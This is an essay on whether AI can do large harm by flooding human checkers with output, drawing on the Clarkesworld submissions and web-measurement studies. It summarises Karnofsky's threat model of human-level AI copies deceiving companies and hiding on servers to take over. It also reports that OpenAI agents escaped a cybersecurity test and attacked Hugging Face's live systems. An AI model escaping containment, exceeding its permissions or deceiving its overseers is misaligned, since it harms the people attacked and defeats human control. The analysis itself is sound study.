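# Whether AI could cause large harm through volume of output rather than superior intelligence

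## The argument and its premises

AI can produce text, code, images and claims faster than people can check or correct them. This could do large harm because courts, journals, agencies and software projects all depend on somebody checking what they receive. Much of the literature on severe AI risk concerns systems that outthink people, but this kind of harm would not require superior general intelligence, meaning ability clearly above that of capable humans across most intellectual tasks. The argument does not imply that AI is weak, and by December 2026 the best systems are well beyond most experts at some tasks.

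The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* faced this problem early. Its founder and editor, Neil Clarke, pays 12 cents a word and takes stories from anyone. He received about 1,100 in a normal month, according to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions*. A few were always plagiarised, and Clarke banned the people who sent them. Fast Company Middle East reported that he banned fewer than 25 people a month before October 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, bans rose to 50 in December and just under 120 in January. In mid-February, Clarke wrote in *A Concerning Trend* (2023) that 38% of the month's submissions so far had ended in a ban. On 20 February more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and he stopped taking new ones. By then he had counted 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to NPR Illinois'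 *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023).

Seven hundred stories in under three weeks is roughly the usual pace, so nearly all of the excess came from machines. The senders wanted the fee. Clarke blamed online personalities who promised their followers quick money with ChatGPT and shared lists of paying magazines. The stories were also bad. *What's AI Slop?* (Solove, 2026) quotes a 2024 magazine article describing a typical one, in which three scientists rescue a collapsing Earth but the plot leaves out how they do it. Clarke had received dozens of versions. By his account, the magazine has never published a machine-written story. It still had to stop accepting submissions, even from human authors, because finding the stories worth buying meant going through all the others.

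In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that many institutions had "relied on the difficulty of writing and cognition to limit volume". A letters page or a court's filing desk could accept submissions from anyone because a letter or a filing took an evening to write, and most people wouldn't spend the time. Recipients could also learn something about the sender from that effort, and losing this information is a separate loss. Schneier and Sanders see AI weakening the same limit on volume in academic journals, lawmakers' mailboxes, open source software, music, schools and hiring. Their essay gives examples but no counts, so it shows how widespread the problem might be but not how bad it is in any one place.

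### The five premises

The argument needs a few terms. Verification is the work of finding out whether a claim, document or program is correct or worth acting on. Verification capacity is how much of that work a person or institution can do in a given time. Verification pressure compares the two:

verification pressure = (items received × checking time per item) ÷ checking time available

When the pressure is above 1, some material goes unchecked. If *Clarkesworld* had just enough readers for its usual 1,100 stories, the doubling in submissions that Clarke expected by the end of February would have raised the pressure to about 2, or somewhat less, since bad stories are quick to reject. Flooding means sending a channel more material than its recipients can examine, on purpose or not. Even five bug reports a week will flood a lone software maintainer if each takes two days to check.

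With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. AI makes output cheap, and its volume is rising. This would be false if machine-made material turned out to be a small or shrinking part of what channels receive.
2. Verification capacity does not rise with it. Cheap and accurate machine checking would defeat this premise, provided it reached the people on the receiving end about as fast as cheap writing did.
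3. Once volume exceeds capacity, institutions and channels work worse. The counterexample would be an institution that ran far over capacity for a long time and still decided as quickly and as well as before. That is possible where people can safely ignore the surplus. A million web pages that nobody opens have volume but no reach, which is the number of people who see or use a piece of content.
4. The damage reaches enough people to count as large. Evidence that the trouble stays inside a few small venues, or passes within months, would refute this.
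5. Remedies do not restore the balance. If filters, fees, quotas or machine reviewers brought back the old speed, quality and openness at a bearable price, the premise would fall.

The conclusion that AI can do large harm without superior general intelligence depends on all five premises. The word "large" needs defining, because people use it to mean very different things. The lowest level is the failure of a single service, such as a magazine that cannot take stories or a court that cannot hear cases in reasonable time. The next is lasting damage across a society, such as a scientific literature that researchers can no longer rely on. The highest is catastrophe, meaning mass death or permanent loss of human control. Evidence that AI can cause harm at one level is weak evidence that it can do so at the next, so someone could accept every premise for a fiction magazine but reject the fourth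 for a civilisation.

The failure at *Clarkesworld* was brief and affected a single service. It also fits the fifth premise awkwardly, because Clarke reopened submissions in March 2023 and has kept them open. He had already rejected simpler remedies. Commercial detectors made too many mistakes and cost too much, a submission fee would have driven off legitimate authors, and an invitation list would have shut out the new and foreign writers he most wanted to find. Instead, he built a program that diverts doubtful stories away from the magazine's first-round readers and into a separate queue, which he reads himself. He moves any misjudged story back to the main queue after a delay of anything from hours to a couple of weeks, and he has published some of these stories.

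In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, Clarke (2026) reports that the magazine received 14,805 stories in 2025, not counting those that led to bans. That was about 130 a month more than the year before. The number of stories he found suspicious, but not certain enough to ban the author, also rose by about 130 a month, so the growth may have been entirely machine-assisted. Clarke says the new process has handled surges much worse than the one that closed the magazine, but it has also added a good deal to his workload and derailed a plan to take stories in other languages. In *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades*, Liptak (2026) counts 241 issues up to the anniversary in October. So the service recovered, with Clarke taking on most of the extra work. A court or a journal may not have someone who writes their own software and is willing to read the suspicious submissions personally.

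### False items, poor items and too many items

Three different troubles often go under the same name: many false items, many poor items, and too many items of any quality.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, worried mainly about false output when he wrote in Communications of the ACM in December 2022. His example was Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, which had just banned answers written with ChatGPT because too few of them were correct. Even a single wrong answer that looks right can do harm, since somebody may act on it. A large number of them makes this worse because the people who could catch the errors don't have time to check them all.

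The items *Clarkesworld* received were poor. Hardly anyone would take them for good work, and the burden lies in sorting them. They are usually called slop, Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025, which the dictionary defines as low-quality digital content, usually made in quantity with AI. The law professors Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, whom Solove quotes, define slop more strictly as AI output that takes little effort to make, puts a lopsided burden on recipients and tends to degrade the field it enters. Their definition describes the complaint well but is poorly suited to testing the argument, because it makes the third premise true by definition. The dictionary's definition leaves open whether slop does any harm.

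The last problem can arise even when nothing is wrong with the individual items. Schneier and Sanders think it is good that AI helps people write to their representatives, since the rich could always hire somebody to do it for them. But if ten thousand people send letters, someone still has to read each one, even if all of them are sincere and well argued. True material can even be used for fraud. The economist Martin Shubik said at a panel in 1971 that a swindler can supply unwary shareholders with financial details and footnotes that they do not understand. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) excerpts his remarks.

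The difference matters for the fifth premise because fact-checking helps against false items and a quality filter helps against poor ones, but neither does much about an excess of sound items. An institution facing that excess can only find more capacity or ration what it has among people who all deserve a hearing. Better AI should make the first two problems milder per item without reducing the excess. Something similar may already be happening at *Clarkesworld*, where the early wave consisted of wholly generated stories and the newer suspicious ones are increasingly partly generated, which makes it harder to be sure about any of them. Whether an excess of sound items counts as "harm" is also most open to dispute, because the same letters produce both the overload and the benefit.

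### Where the argument comes from

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1971 that information consumes the attention of those who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to the way a world with many rabbits runs short of lettuce. He also held that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient. Conversable Economist (2015) prints long extracts from his paper, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*.

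One of Simon's examples, which Caulfield reproduces, was a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever there was a lot of news. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials, up to the foreign minister, could read the larger volume. Simon concluded from such mistakes that a new information system relieves an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. The same test applies to an AI system bought to help with the reading.

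He was fairly relaxed about the danger, though. People had always had neighbours who could talk faster than anyone could refute them, and had learned to wait until the next day, when they found the flaw in the argument. His father's rule was never to sign anything in front of a salesman. Waiting works for a person who is free to delay an answer, but it is less useful to an official with a deadline.

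Computer security has long dealt with deliberate harm through volume. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a server more requests than it can handle, so its real users get no reply. Each request can be ordinary, and the attacker does not have to break into anything. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) applied the idea to information. It listed "denial-of-information attacks", in which bots swamp a channel with noise that is "false or merely distracting". That wording includes accurate material that does harm only by getting in the way.

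A year later, OpenAI raised this worry about one of its own systems. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text it was given, and said the company would hold back the full version for fear that it would be used to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language "at scale". The feared uses were misleading news, impersonation, faked posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). GPT-2 was not clever. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics only about half its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

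In 2019 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google, went to an OpenAI dinner to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. He recalls this with some embarrassment in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025), where he writes that GPT-2 hurt nobody only because it was too incompetent to, and that the people who worried about its successors were right. This counts against the crudest form of the volume argument, since cheap text existed in 2019 and no known disaster followed. The quantity of output apparently matters only once the output is good enough to be worth sending and takes the recipient more than a glance to assess. The stories that closed *Clarkesworld* met both conditions, though only narrowly.

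By the end of 2022, Marcus was arguing that the new systems were dangerous because they were unreliable, easy to automate, and almost free to run. By comparison, he noted, the Russian troll farms of 2016 had spent more than a million dollars a month. In March 2023, he wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that "you don't have to be superintelligent to create serious problems", and warned of mediocre AI that is unreliable and widely deployed. Part of his case there has little to do with volume. He rightly observes that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world, but that person would be dangerous because of his access and would need to act only once.

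Carlini comes closer to the volume argument. He expects some attacks to do damage because they scale, not because they require much raw intelligence. He also expects AI systems in ordinary use to make millions of individually small mistakes. He finds it entirely plausible that they could cause a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people. That is a few dollars each, so hardly any of the victims would have reason to report it.

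## Whether volume can be told apart from intelligence

AI can do harm through volume rather than superior intelligence only if the two are different. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to doubt that they are. He described three ways a system could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working as one system. To meet Bostrom's condition for this third form, according to the reference entry *Collective superintelligence*, the system's performance across many very general domains must vastly outstrip "that of any current cognitive system".

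A collective superintelligence doesn't need exceptional members. Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. He counts its civilisation as a collective superintelligence even if its people are only loosely connected. On this view, enough ordinary thinking is a kind of superior intelligence, so people who warn about volume are also warning about intelligence.

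But Bostrom's condition concerns how well the whole system performs, and a large output does not guarantee that. Ten thousand people who each write a bad story are no better at fiction than one of them. To get more out of a group, somebody has to divide the work, share results and keep the good ones. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Bostrom thinks collectives do best on problems that split into parts people can solve and verify independently. Pilgrim, Morford and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, likewise find that groups have more information, memory and processing capacity than individuals but also face problems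 of coordination and cooperation. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, even large companies fall short of Bostrom's standard.

Scientific progress may grow much more slowly than the number of scientists. A commenter on the reading group's notes used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of journals, and probably of scientists, grew by about as much, so the overall rate of progress would have stayed flat. The commenter thought this was because the scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The estimate is rough and cannot settle that dispute, but under either explanation, a thousand times as many minds probably would not make a thousand times as many discoveries.

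Volume becomes intelligence when the system that produces the output also sorts and combines it. In flooding, the recipient has to sort it, as when people sent machine-written stories to *Clarkesworld* and left Neil Clarke to find out whether any were worth reading.

### A population of human-level copies

The best-known argument that AI could be catastrophic without being smarter than people also relies on numbers. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, borrows his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposes that a system able to do any job a person can do remotely arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. Then

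10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years of running time.

With as much computing as the training used, the developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money and rent more computers. They could also research ways to run more copies on the same machines, which might bring their number into the billions. If they then turned on humanity, they would need servers that people could not switch off. Karnofsky thinks they could get these by recruiting human allies or deceiving the companies that run them. From there, they could develop weapons and take over other computer systems until they could overpower everyone else.

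The copies in this story don't need to be cleverer than a capable person, and Karnofsky wrote it partly to show that the danger does not depend on superintelligence. His argument is still very different from the one about flooding. His copies have the skills of highly paid scientists, engineers and traders, and they coordinate with one another. He assumes for the sake of argument that they want to overthrow humanity. The people who flooded *Clarkesworld* needed no such skill, did not have to work together and only wanted the fee. Overloaded checkers also play little part in Karnofsky's story, and he worries much less about AI-made misinformation than about takeover because he considers civilisation robust.

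Reasoning models have since cast doubt on his population estimate, because they work through a problem at length before answering and so are more expensive to run. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from January 2025, argues that if the first human-level systems cost as much as OpenAI's o3 did at its highest setting, about $3,000 a task, a takeover by a huge population of copies becomes much less plausible. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that if a developer improves a model by using 100 times as much computing on each task, it can run only 1% as many tasks at once. He adds that the first human-level systems might even cost more than the people they could replace. In a later piece, Ord notes that a company can't spread these costs over many answers, as it can with training costs, because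 it pays them again with every answer.

A hundredfold increase in cost would reduce Karnofsky's figure to 3 million copies, which by his own comparison is still more than ten times the workforce of Google or Intel. The higher cost may also be temporary. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that the price of a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about five to ten a year on tracked benchmarks. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would disappear in two to three years, although the most capable model at any time has become more expensive. The higher cost would therefore give people some time, but it probably wouldn't prevent a large population of copies.

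The number of copies also matters less than it first seems. In an appendix, Karnofsky argues that even in a world running very few human-level systems, a single one might break into some servers, copy itself, find human allies and grow from that base. If so, the danger comes from the ability to break in and stay hidden, and the huge population is a result of the system's success rather than a condition for it. A large population could also be hard to use, as a manager who suddenly received a million new employees would struggle to give them useful work, though some of the copies could presumably manage the others. Karnofsky's argument may well be right about takeover, but it gives little support to the idea that quantity alone does the damage.

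### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The hardest case for telling volume apart from intelligence is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for some 90 years whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, and a correct answer carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model that can use tools and work unsupervised for long periods) took 88 hours to prove that such a flow can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours.

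The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that this is about 100 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute during normal working hours would need more than 3,000 years to read it all. The write-up of the proof is 166 pages long, and nobody had to read the rest of the output because Lean could confirm the proof without it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still had to make sure the statement Lean had checked was the one mathematicians cared about.

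The proof depended on more than the number of agents. The model was considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest public model at the time. OpenAI's staff also steered the work. After a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. Later they used a coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, including to the group that found the proof. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. According to Quanta Magazine, the work also relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years.

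Producing this volume of output was also expensive. An OpenAI researcher told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated on his weblog that the roughly 300 billion tokens from all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the list price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

### What a checker does to 10,000 attempts

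A simpler case shows what repetition can do by itself. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 0.001 chance of being right, and the attempts are independent, so that one failure makes another no more likely. The chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts is right is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995.

A system that is right once in 1,000 tries will almost certainly produce at least one right answer in 10,000 tries. On average, it will produce 10 right answers and 9,990 wrong ones. A quick and perfect checker can pick out the right ones. Without any checker, an answer chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of being right, the same as a single try. A person who can check one answer an hour would need about 1,000 hours on average, or half a working year, to find the first right one.

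When right answers are rare, even a fairly good checker can accept mostly wrong ones. If 10 of 10,000 answers are right, a checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones will pass 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones, so about ten of every eleven accepted answers will be wrong. For most accepted answers to be right, the checker must accept fewer than about one in 1,000 wrong answers, and this limit gets stricter as right answers become rarer.

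The same attempts amount to high ability if a reliable checker can pick out the good ones, but otherwise somebody has to sort through them. Mathematics is unusual in having a checker as good as Lean. Editors have nothing like it for stories, nor do judges for legal arguments, so a method that solves hard problems in mathematics may mostly create work for other people in other fields.

The calculation is too generous in one respect, because copies of the same model share blind spots. If none of them can find an idea that a proof requires, every attempt will fail. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and Lean to check the proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). A near-perfect checker was available for all 68, so the lack of a checker cannot explain the failures. More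 money or a newer model might do better, but repetition only helps if the model is capable of producing a right answer.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, worked without such a checker. They ran Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures that a database of Erdős problems listed as open, then used AI to narrow down the answers by checking them in ordinary language. Human experts had to evaluate the answers that remained. The project addressed 13 of the 700 conjectures.

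### When the pile is worth reading

Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave groups of commercially available agents a research topic or a whole field, access to the literature, and an instruction to make useful progress and not stop. The researchers contributed no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers, mostly in optimisation theory, and 22 of these were complete drafts. In one run, the agents wrote more notes on the first day than the two researchers could read in a week, and the researchers estimate that a full review would take them months.

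Gusev and Bernal Neira judge most of the work solid research of ordinary importance, and found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. The work's quality adds to the burden of review. "Noise could be ignored, but this output merits review," they write. Computer checks covered some of the mathematical claims, but the researchers had not yet confirmed that the checked statements matched those in the drafts. Someone would also have to decide which results were new or useful.

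This case is hard to classify as either intelligence or volume. The agents can do work that most people could not, and if the papers are correct, the whole collection is more than a typical researcher publishes in years. But most of the individual advances are of the usual size, and reviewers struggle because they receive so many at once. The agents did some of the sorting by reviewing one another's work before handing it over, but the system's owners still had months of reading to do.

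### What people could already do

People flooded search results, journals and comment sections long before AI could write. Content farms pay writers small sums for large numbers of articles that attract search traffic. Paper mills sell fabricated research to scientists who need publications, and some governments and companies pay people to post comments under false names. None of these operations depends on brilliant workers, which supports the idea that people of ordinary intelligence can do harm through volume. But because these operations predate AI, AI may add little to them.

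The formula for verification pressure multiplies the number of items by the time needed to check each one. AI raises the number of items by making writing cheaper and faster. It can also raise the checking time by making the items more varied and good enough to pass at first sight. If there are ten times as many items and each takes twice as long to check, the work increases 20-fold.

AI lowers the cost of even skilled work. Gusev and Bernal Neira paid $800 a month for their subscriptions. The same use would have cost more than $15,000 at the providers' metered rates, or about $330 for each potential paper. They note that people could in principle have produced the same volume, given more time and talent. But a troll farm needs managers as well as writers, while nobody directed this work. They consider that new, along with the low cost and the speed.

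Speed matters because recipients respond slowly. A magazine or a court has to find and train more readers before it can handle more text. The flood of submissions at *Clarkesworld* built up within three months of ChatGPT's release, and a human content farm would have needed to recruit writers to grow that fast.

Mass-produced text takes longer to sort when each copy is worded differently. A clerk who receives 10,000 copies of a form letter can read one and count the rest. If a machine has reworded each of them, the clerk has to read every letter to discover that they all make the same point. The early stories at *Clarkesworld* were probably easier to reject because they were nearly identical.

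Passable quality requires some intelligence. A flood only works if the output takes some effort to dismiss, and GPT-2 could seldom produce output like that. Beyond that level, more intelligence could make output harder to check, by hiding errors better, or easier, if the system supplied a proof that a machine could check. Lower cost is probably the largest of the four changes, because it lets people with very little to gain send a great deal.

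### A working test

In practice, a harm comes from volume rather than intelligence if it would remain even if each item were no better than an average person's work, but would vanish if the volume fell to what people would have produced without AI. For specialised work, "average person" has to mean an average person in that field, since most people cannot write a court filing or a mathematics paper.

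The closure of *Clarkesworld* passes the test easily. The stories were worse than most human submissions, and Clarke could have read them at the usual volume. The backlog at Purdue also passes, because ordinary papers arriving at a researcher's usual rate of a few a year would not have overwhelmed anyone. Gary Marcus's idiot with the nuclear codes fails on the second question, since one act by one person is already human volume. Karnofsky's takeover also fails on that question if a single skilled system could start the process. A human paper mill that never uses AI does its damage at human volume, so the test rightly does not attribute that damage to AI.

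The test gives no clear answer where skill and numbers each increase the effect of the other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that investigators counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Breaking into a company takes skills that most people lack, though an average security professional may have them. It is much harder to say whether seven agents could have done what 700 did.

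## How much published text is machine-written, and what that does to the web

The argument's first premise is that AI makes output cheap to produce and that the volume of output is rising. Researchers have measured this volume most thoroughly for text on the open web, where their headline estimates of the machine-written share range from 10% to 50%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what they counted.

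*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a Pew Research Center study of 490,000 English-language web pages. The researchers drew the pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month, taking 10,000 at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page with Open Pangram, a program that rates text from 0 (written by a person) to 1 (written by AI). In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages scored at least 0.2, the study's cutoff. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% did.

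Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled only new web pages, which they dated by the month the Internet Archive first saved them. They aimed for 10,000 pages a month from August 2022 to May 2025 and took at most one per site, so large sites counted no more than small ones. They kept the longest paragraph of each page if it was in English and had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, Pangram's commercial detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT.

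### Stock and flow

The 10% describes a stock, meaning everything online at a given moment, including pages that nobody has touched since 2009. The 35% describes a flow, meaning what people have added recently. If AI wrote 35% of the pages published since ChatGPT and none of the earlier ones, then

AI share of all pages = 35% × (newer pages ÷ all pages).

This gives 10% when newer pages make up about 29% of the total. That share is plausible but hard to check, because only 10% to 15% of the pages in a crawl carry a date. Pew Research Center points out that dated pages are not a random sample, so its 35% may not hold for undated ones. The 35% matches the Internet Archive's figure exactly partly by luck, since Pew's figure covers everything from late 2022 to mid-2026 that was still online, while the Internet Archive's covers what appeared around the middle of 2025.

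Because new pages gradually replace old ones, the share of machine-written text on the whole web would keep climbing for years even if its share of new pages stopped rising. For articles, that share may already have stopped rising. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that AI mainly wrote about half of new English-language articles in early 2025, and that the share had barely moved by early 2026. Graphite, a marketing firm, counted only articles and lists, which companies often publish to attract search traffic. That may be why its figure is higher than 35%.

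He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, classified whole sites instead of pages and found the same gap between old and new. Machines had written most of the text on 7.3% of the sites they sampled from 2020 to 2026, but on 20.9% of those that first appeared in their sample in early 2026. All these figures are far below an earlier forecast. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, published an estimate that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026 (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025).

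### How detectors work and err

Some detectors, such as Pangram's, are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples what distinguishes human from machine writing. Others, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since machines tend to pick words that other models would expect. He and Govindan found that their system, which uses Binoculars, wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible, probably because language models have largely memorised the Bible.

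A detector can flag human text as machine-written (a false positive) or miss machine text, and reducing one error usually increases the other. On one standard test, cutting the Binoculars detector's false positives from 5% to 1% raised its misses from 20% to 27%.

False positives distort an estimate most when machine text is rare:

flagged share = (AI share × detection rate) + (human share × false-positive rate).

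A detector's false positives distort estimates of machine-written text most when the true share is low. Suppose a detector flags every AI-written page but also 1% of human-written pages. If AI wrote 1% of all pages, the detector will flag 1.99%, which is nearly double the true share, and people will have written about half of the flagged pages. If AI wrote 5%, the detector will flag 5.95%, and about a sixth of those flags will be wrong. If AI wrote 35%, it will flag 35.65%, which is close to the true share.

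People put very little AI text online before 2022, so older web pages help show how often a detector flags human writing by mistake. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of the pages from 2021. Pew Research Center attributes much of that 1% to error, because Pangram's commercial detector flagged very few pages from the early crawls. Subtracting the full 1% lowers the July 2026 figure from 10% to about 9%, so most of the rise must be real.

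The figures for universities and governments are much less reliable. In the first half of 2026, Open Pangram flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. For .gov, that was five pages out of 669. It had already flagged 0.4% of .gov pages in early 2021, so some of those five are probably errors too.

Detectors also miss some machine-written text, which makes estimates too low, and they miss more as models improve. After the website company Wix overhauled its AI site-writing tool in September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the new version, and their system caught none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. They therefore treat their 20.9% estimate as a lower bound. The corresponding share for sites that first appeared in early 2025 was 25.0%, and they suspect it fell later because their system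 misses sites made with newer models.

Pangram's commercial detector did much better, correctly sorting all 1,320 pages in a test that mixed text from the new Wix sites with pages from 2014. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts and caught every machine-written one. With only 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran a newer version of Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. The open version, which is cheap enough for large surveys, caught only 72% of the machine text in one English test and 36% in a test of other languages.

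Even with a perfect detector, researchers would still have to decide what counts as AI writing. Most of these studies combine text that a machine wrote from scratch with text that a person wrote and a machine revised. Someone who uses a chatbot to correct their English adds nothing to the volume of text on the web, but may still raise the measured share. Detectors also do badly on texts under about 50 words, so the studies leave out most individual comments, reviews and social media posts, where flooding may be easiest.

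Nearly all of the surveys also depend on Pangram, so a blind spot shared by its detectors would affect most of the published figures. Pangram gave research credits or a grant to two of the academic teams. Both say it had no influence on their work, and Dolezal and colleagues applied for the grant only after testing four detectors and choosing Pangram's.

### A tenth or a third

Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, 24% of readable pages contained text that AI had written or edited. They used 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls between 2019 and 2026. They tried to correct for false positives, which they estimated from the crawls before 2022, and for misses, which they estimated from labelled test texts. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

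They put the share among English-only pages at 32.8%. That is more than three times the 10% from a month earlier, although both teams sampled the same archive and relied mainly on the same detector. Machine text that the detector missed explains little of the gap. If Open Pangram catches 72% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, the 10% becomes (10 − 1) ÷ (72 − 1) × 100 ≈ 13%.

The two teams also prepared the text differently. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other repeated material and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Leaving out short pages probably raised their figure, since they found AI text on 30% of long pages and 15% of short ones. They must also have set the detector to flag text more readily, because it flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022 in their study and about 1% in the other. A setting that produces more false alarms will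 usually also catch more lightly edited text.

Their margin of error for the 24% is less than a percentage point, which seems too narrow. It depends on how often the detector catches AI text on real web pages, which they had to infer from test collections. Their second detector, Binoculars, was a weak check because, by their own calculation, it performed little better than chance on web pages. Taken together, the two studies suggest that AI wrote or edited between roughly a tenth and a third of English-language pages by the summer of 2026.

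The studies agree more about where AI text appears. Visokay and colleagues also found much more of it on .com pages (29.5%) than on .edu or .gov pages (about 6%). They ranked sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. The least connected 99%, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, hold about 70% of pages and account for nearly 80% of the growth in AI text. The share of AI text was 11.6% in the most connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive.

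### More text, or the same amount from machines

These percentages measure the share of text that is machine-written, not the total amount. If AI writes 35% of new pages and people write as much as they did before, total output has grown to 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5 times its old level, and readers and search engines have more pages to deal with. If each machine-written page has replaced a human one, the share is still 35% but total output has not grown.

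Common Crawl's data can't show which case is closer to the truth. Each of its crawls from 2019 to 2026 contained between 1.1 and 2.1 billion readable pages, but their size depends on how much the archive chooses to collect. He and Govindan provide better evidence. They found sites through Bing searches and compared how many new pages the Internet Archive saved from each one before and after ChatGPT's release. The typical number rose to 2.3 times its earlier level for sites that now consist mostly of machine text, and fell to 0.7 times for other sites. Owners who wanted to expand may have been the most likely to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the sites that are now mostly machine text published far more than before, which fits the first premise better than simple replacement.

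A small number of people can add a great deal of machine-written text to the web. He and Govindan traced 18 sites to a single advertising account. Each covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to an invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together they hold more than 290,000 posts, an average of about 16,000 per site.

The evidence on the reach of these pages conflicts. Graphite says that AI-generated articles largely fail to appear in Google or ChatGPT, and suspects this is why publishers stopped increasing the share of such articles. But when He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to questions through Bing in 2025, 44% of the searches returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the first ten results. Bing ranked such sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 against 11. The results may differ because the search engines differ, or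 because how-to questions attract this kind of site. Either way, the number of pages published is a poor guide to what people read.

### What changes in the text itself

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about AI text and surveyed American adults about them. They correlated the amount of AI text in each monthly sample with a measure of each feared effect. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean they have no straight-line relationship.

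In months with more AI text, pages were more alike in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56). With six tests, there is about a one in four chance that at least one will look significant by accident, but both of these results remain significant after the usual correction for that. The other four tests found no significant link between AI text and more factual errors, fewer links to sources, wordier writing or a more uniform style.

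The survey answers were much gloomier. According to the paper, 75% of respondents agreed that they were meeting false information more often as AI text spread, although the three percentages given for this question add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong. On style, 83% thought individual voices were disappearing. People may be right about their own experience even if the average web page has not become less accurate, because nobody reads a random sample of the web.

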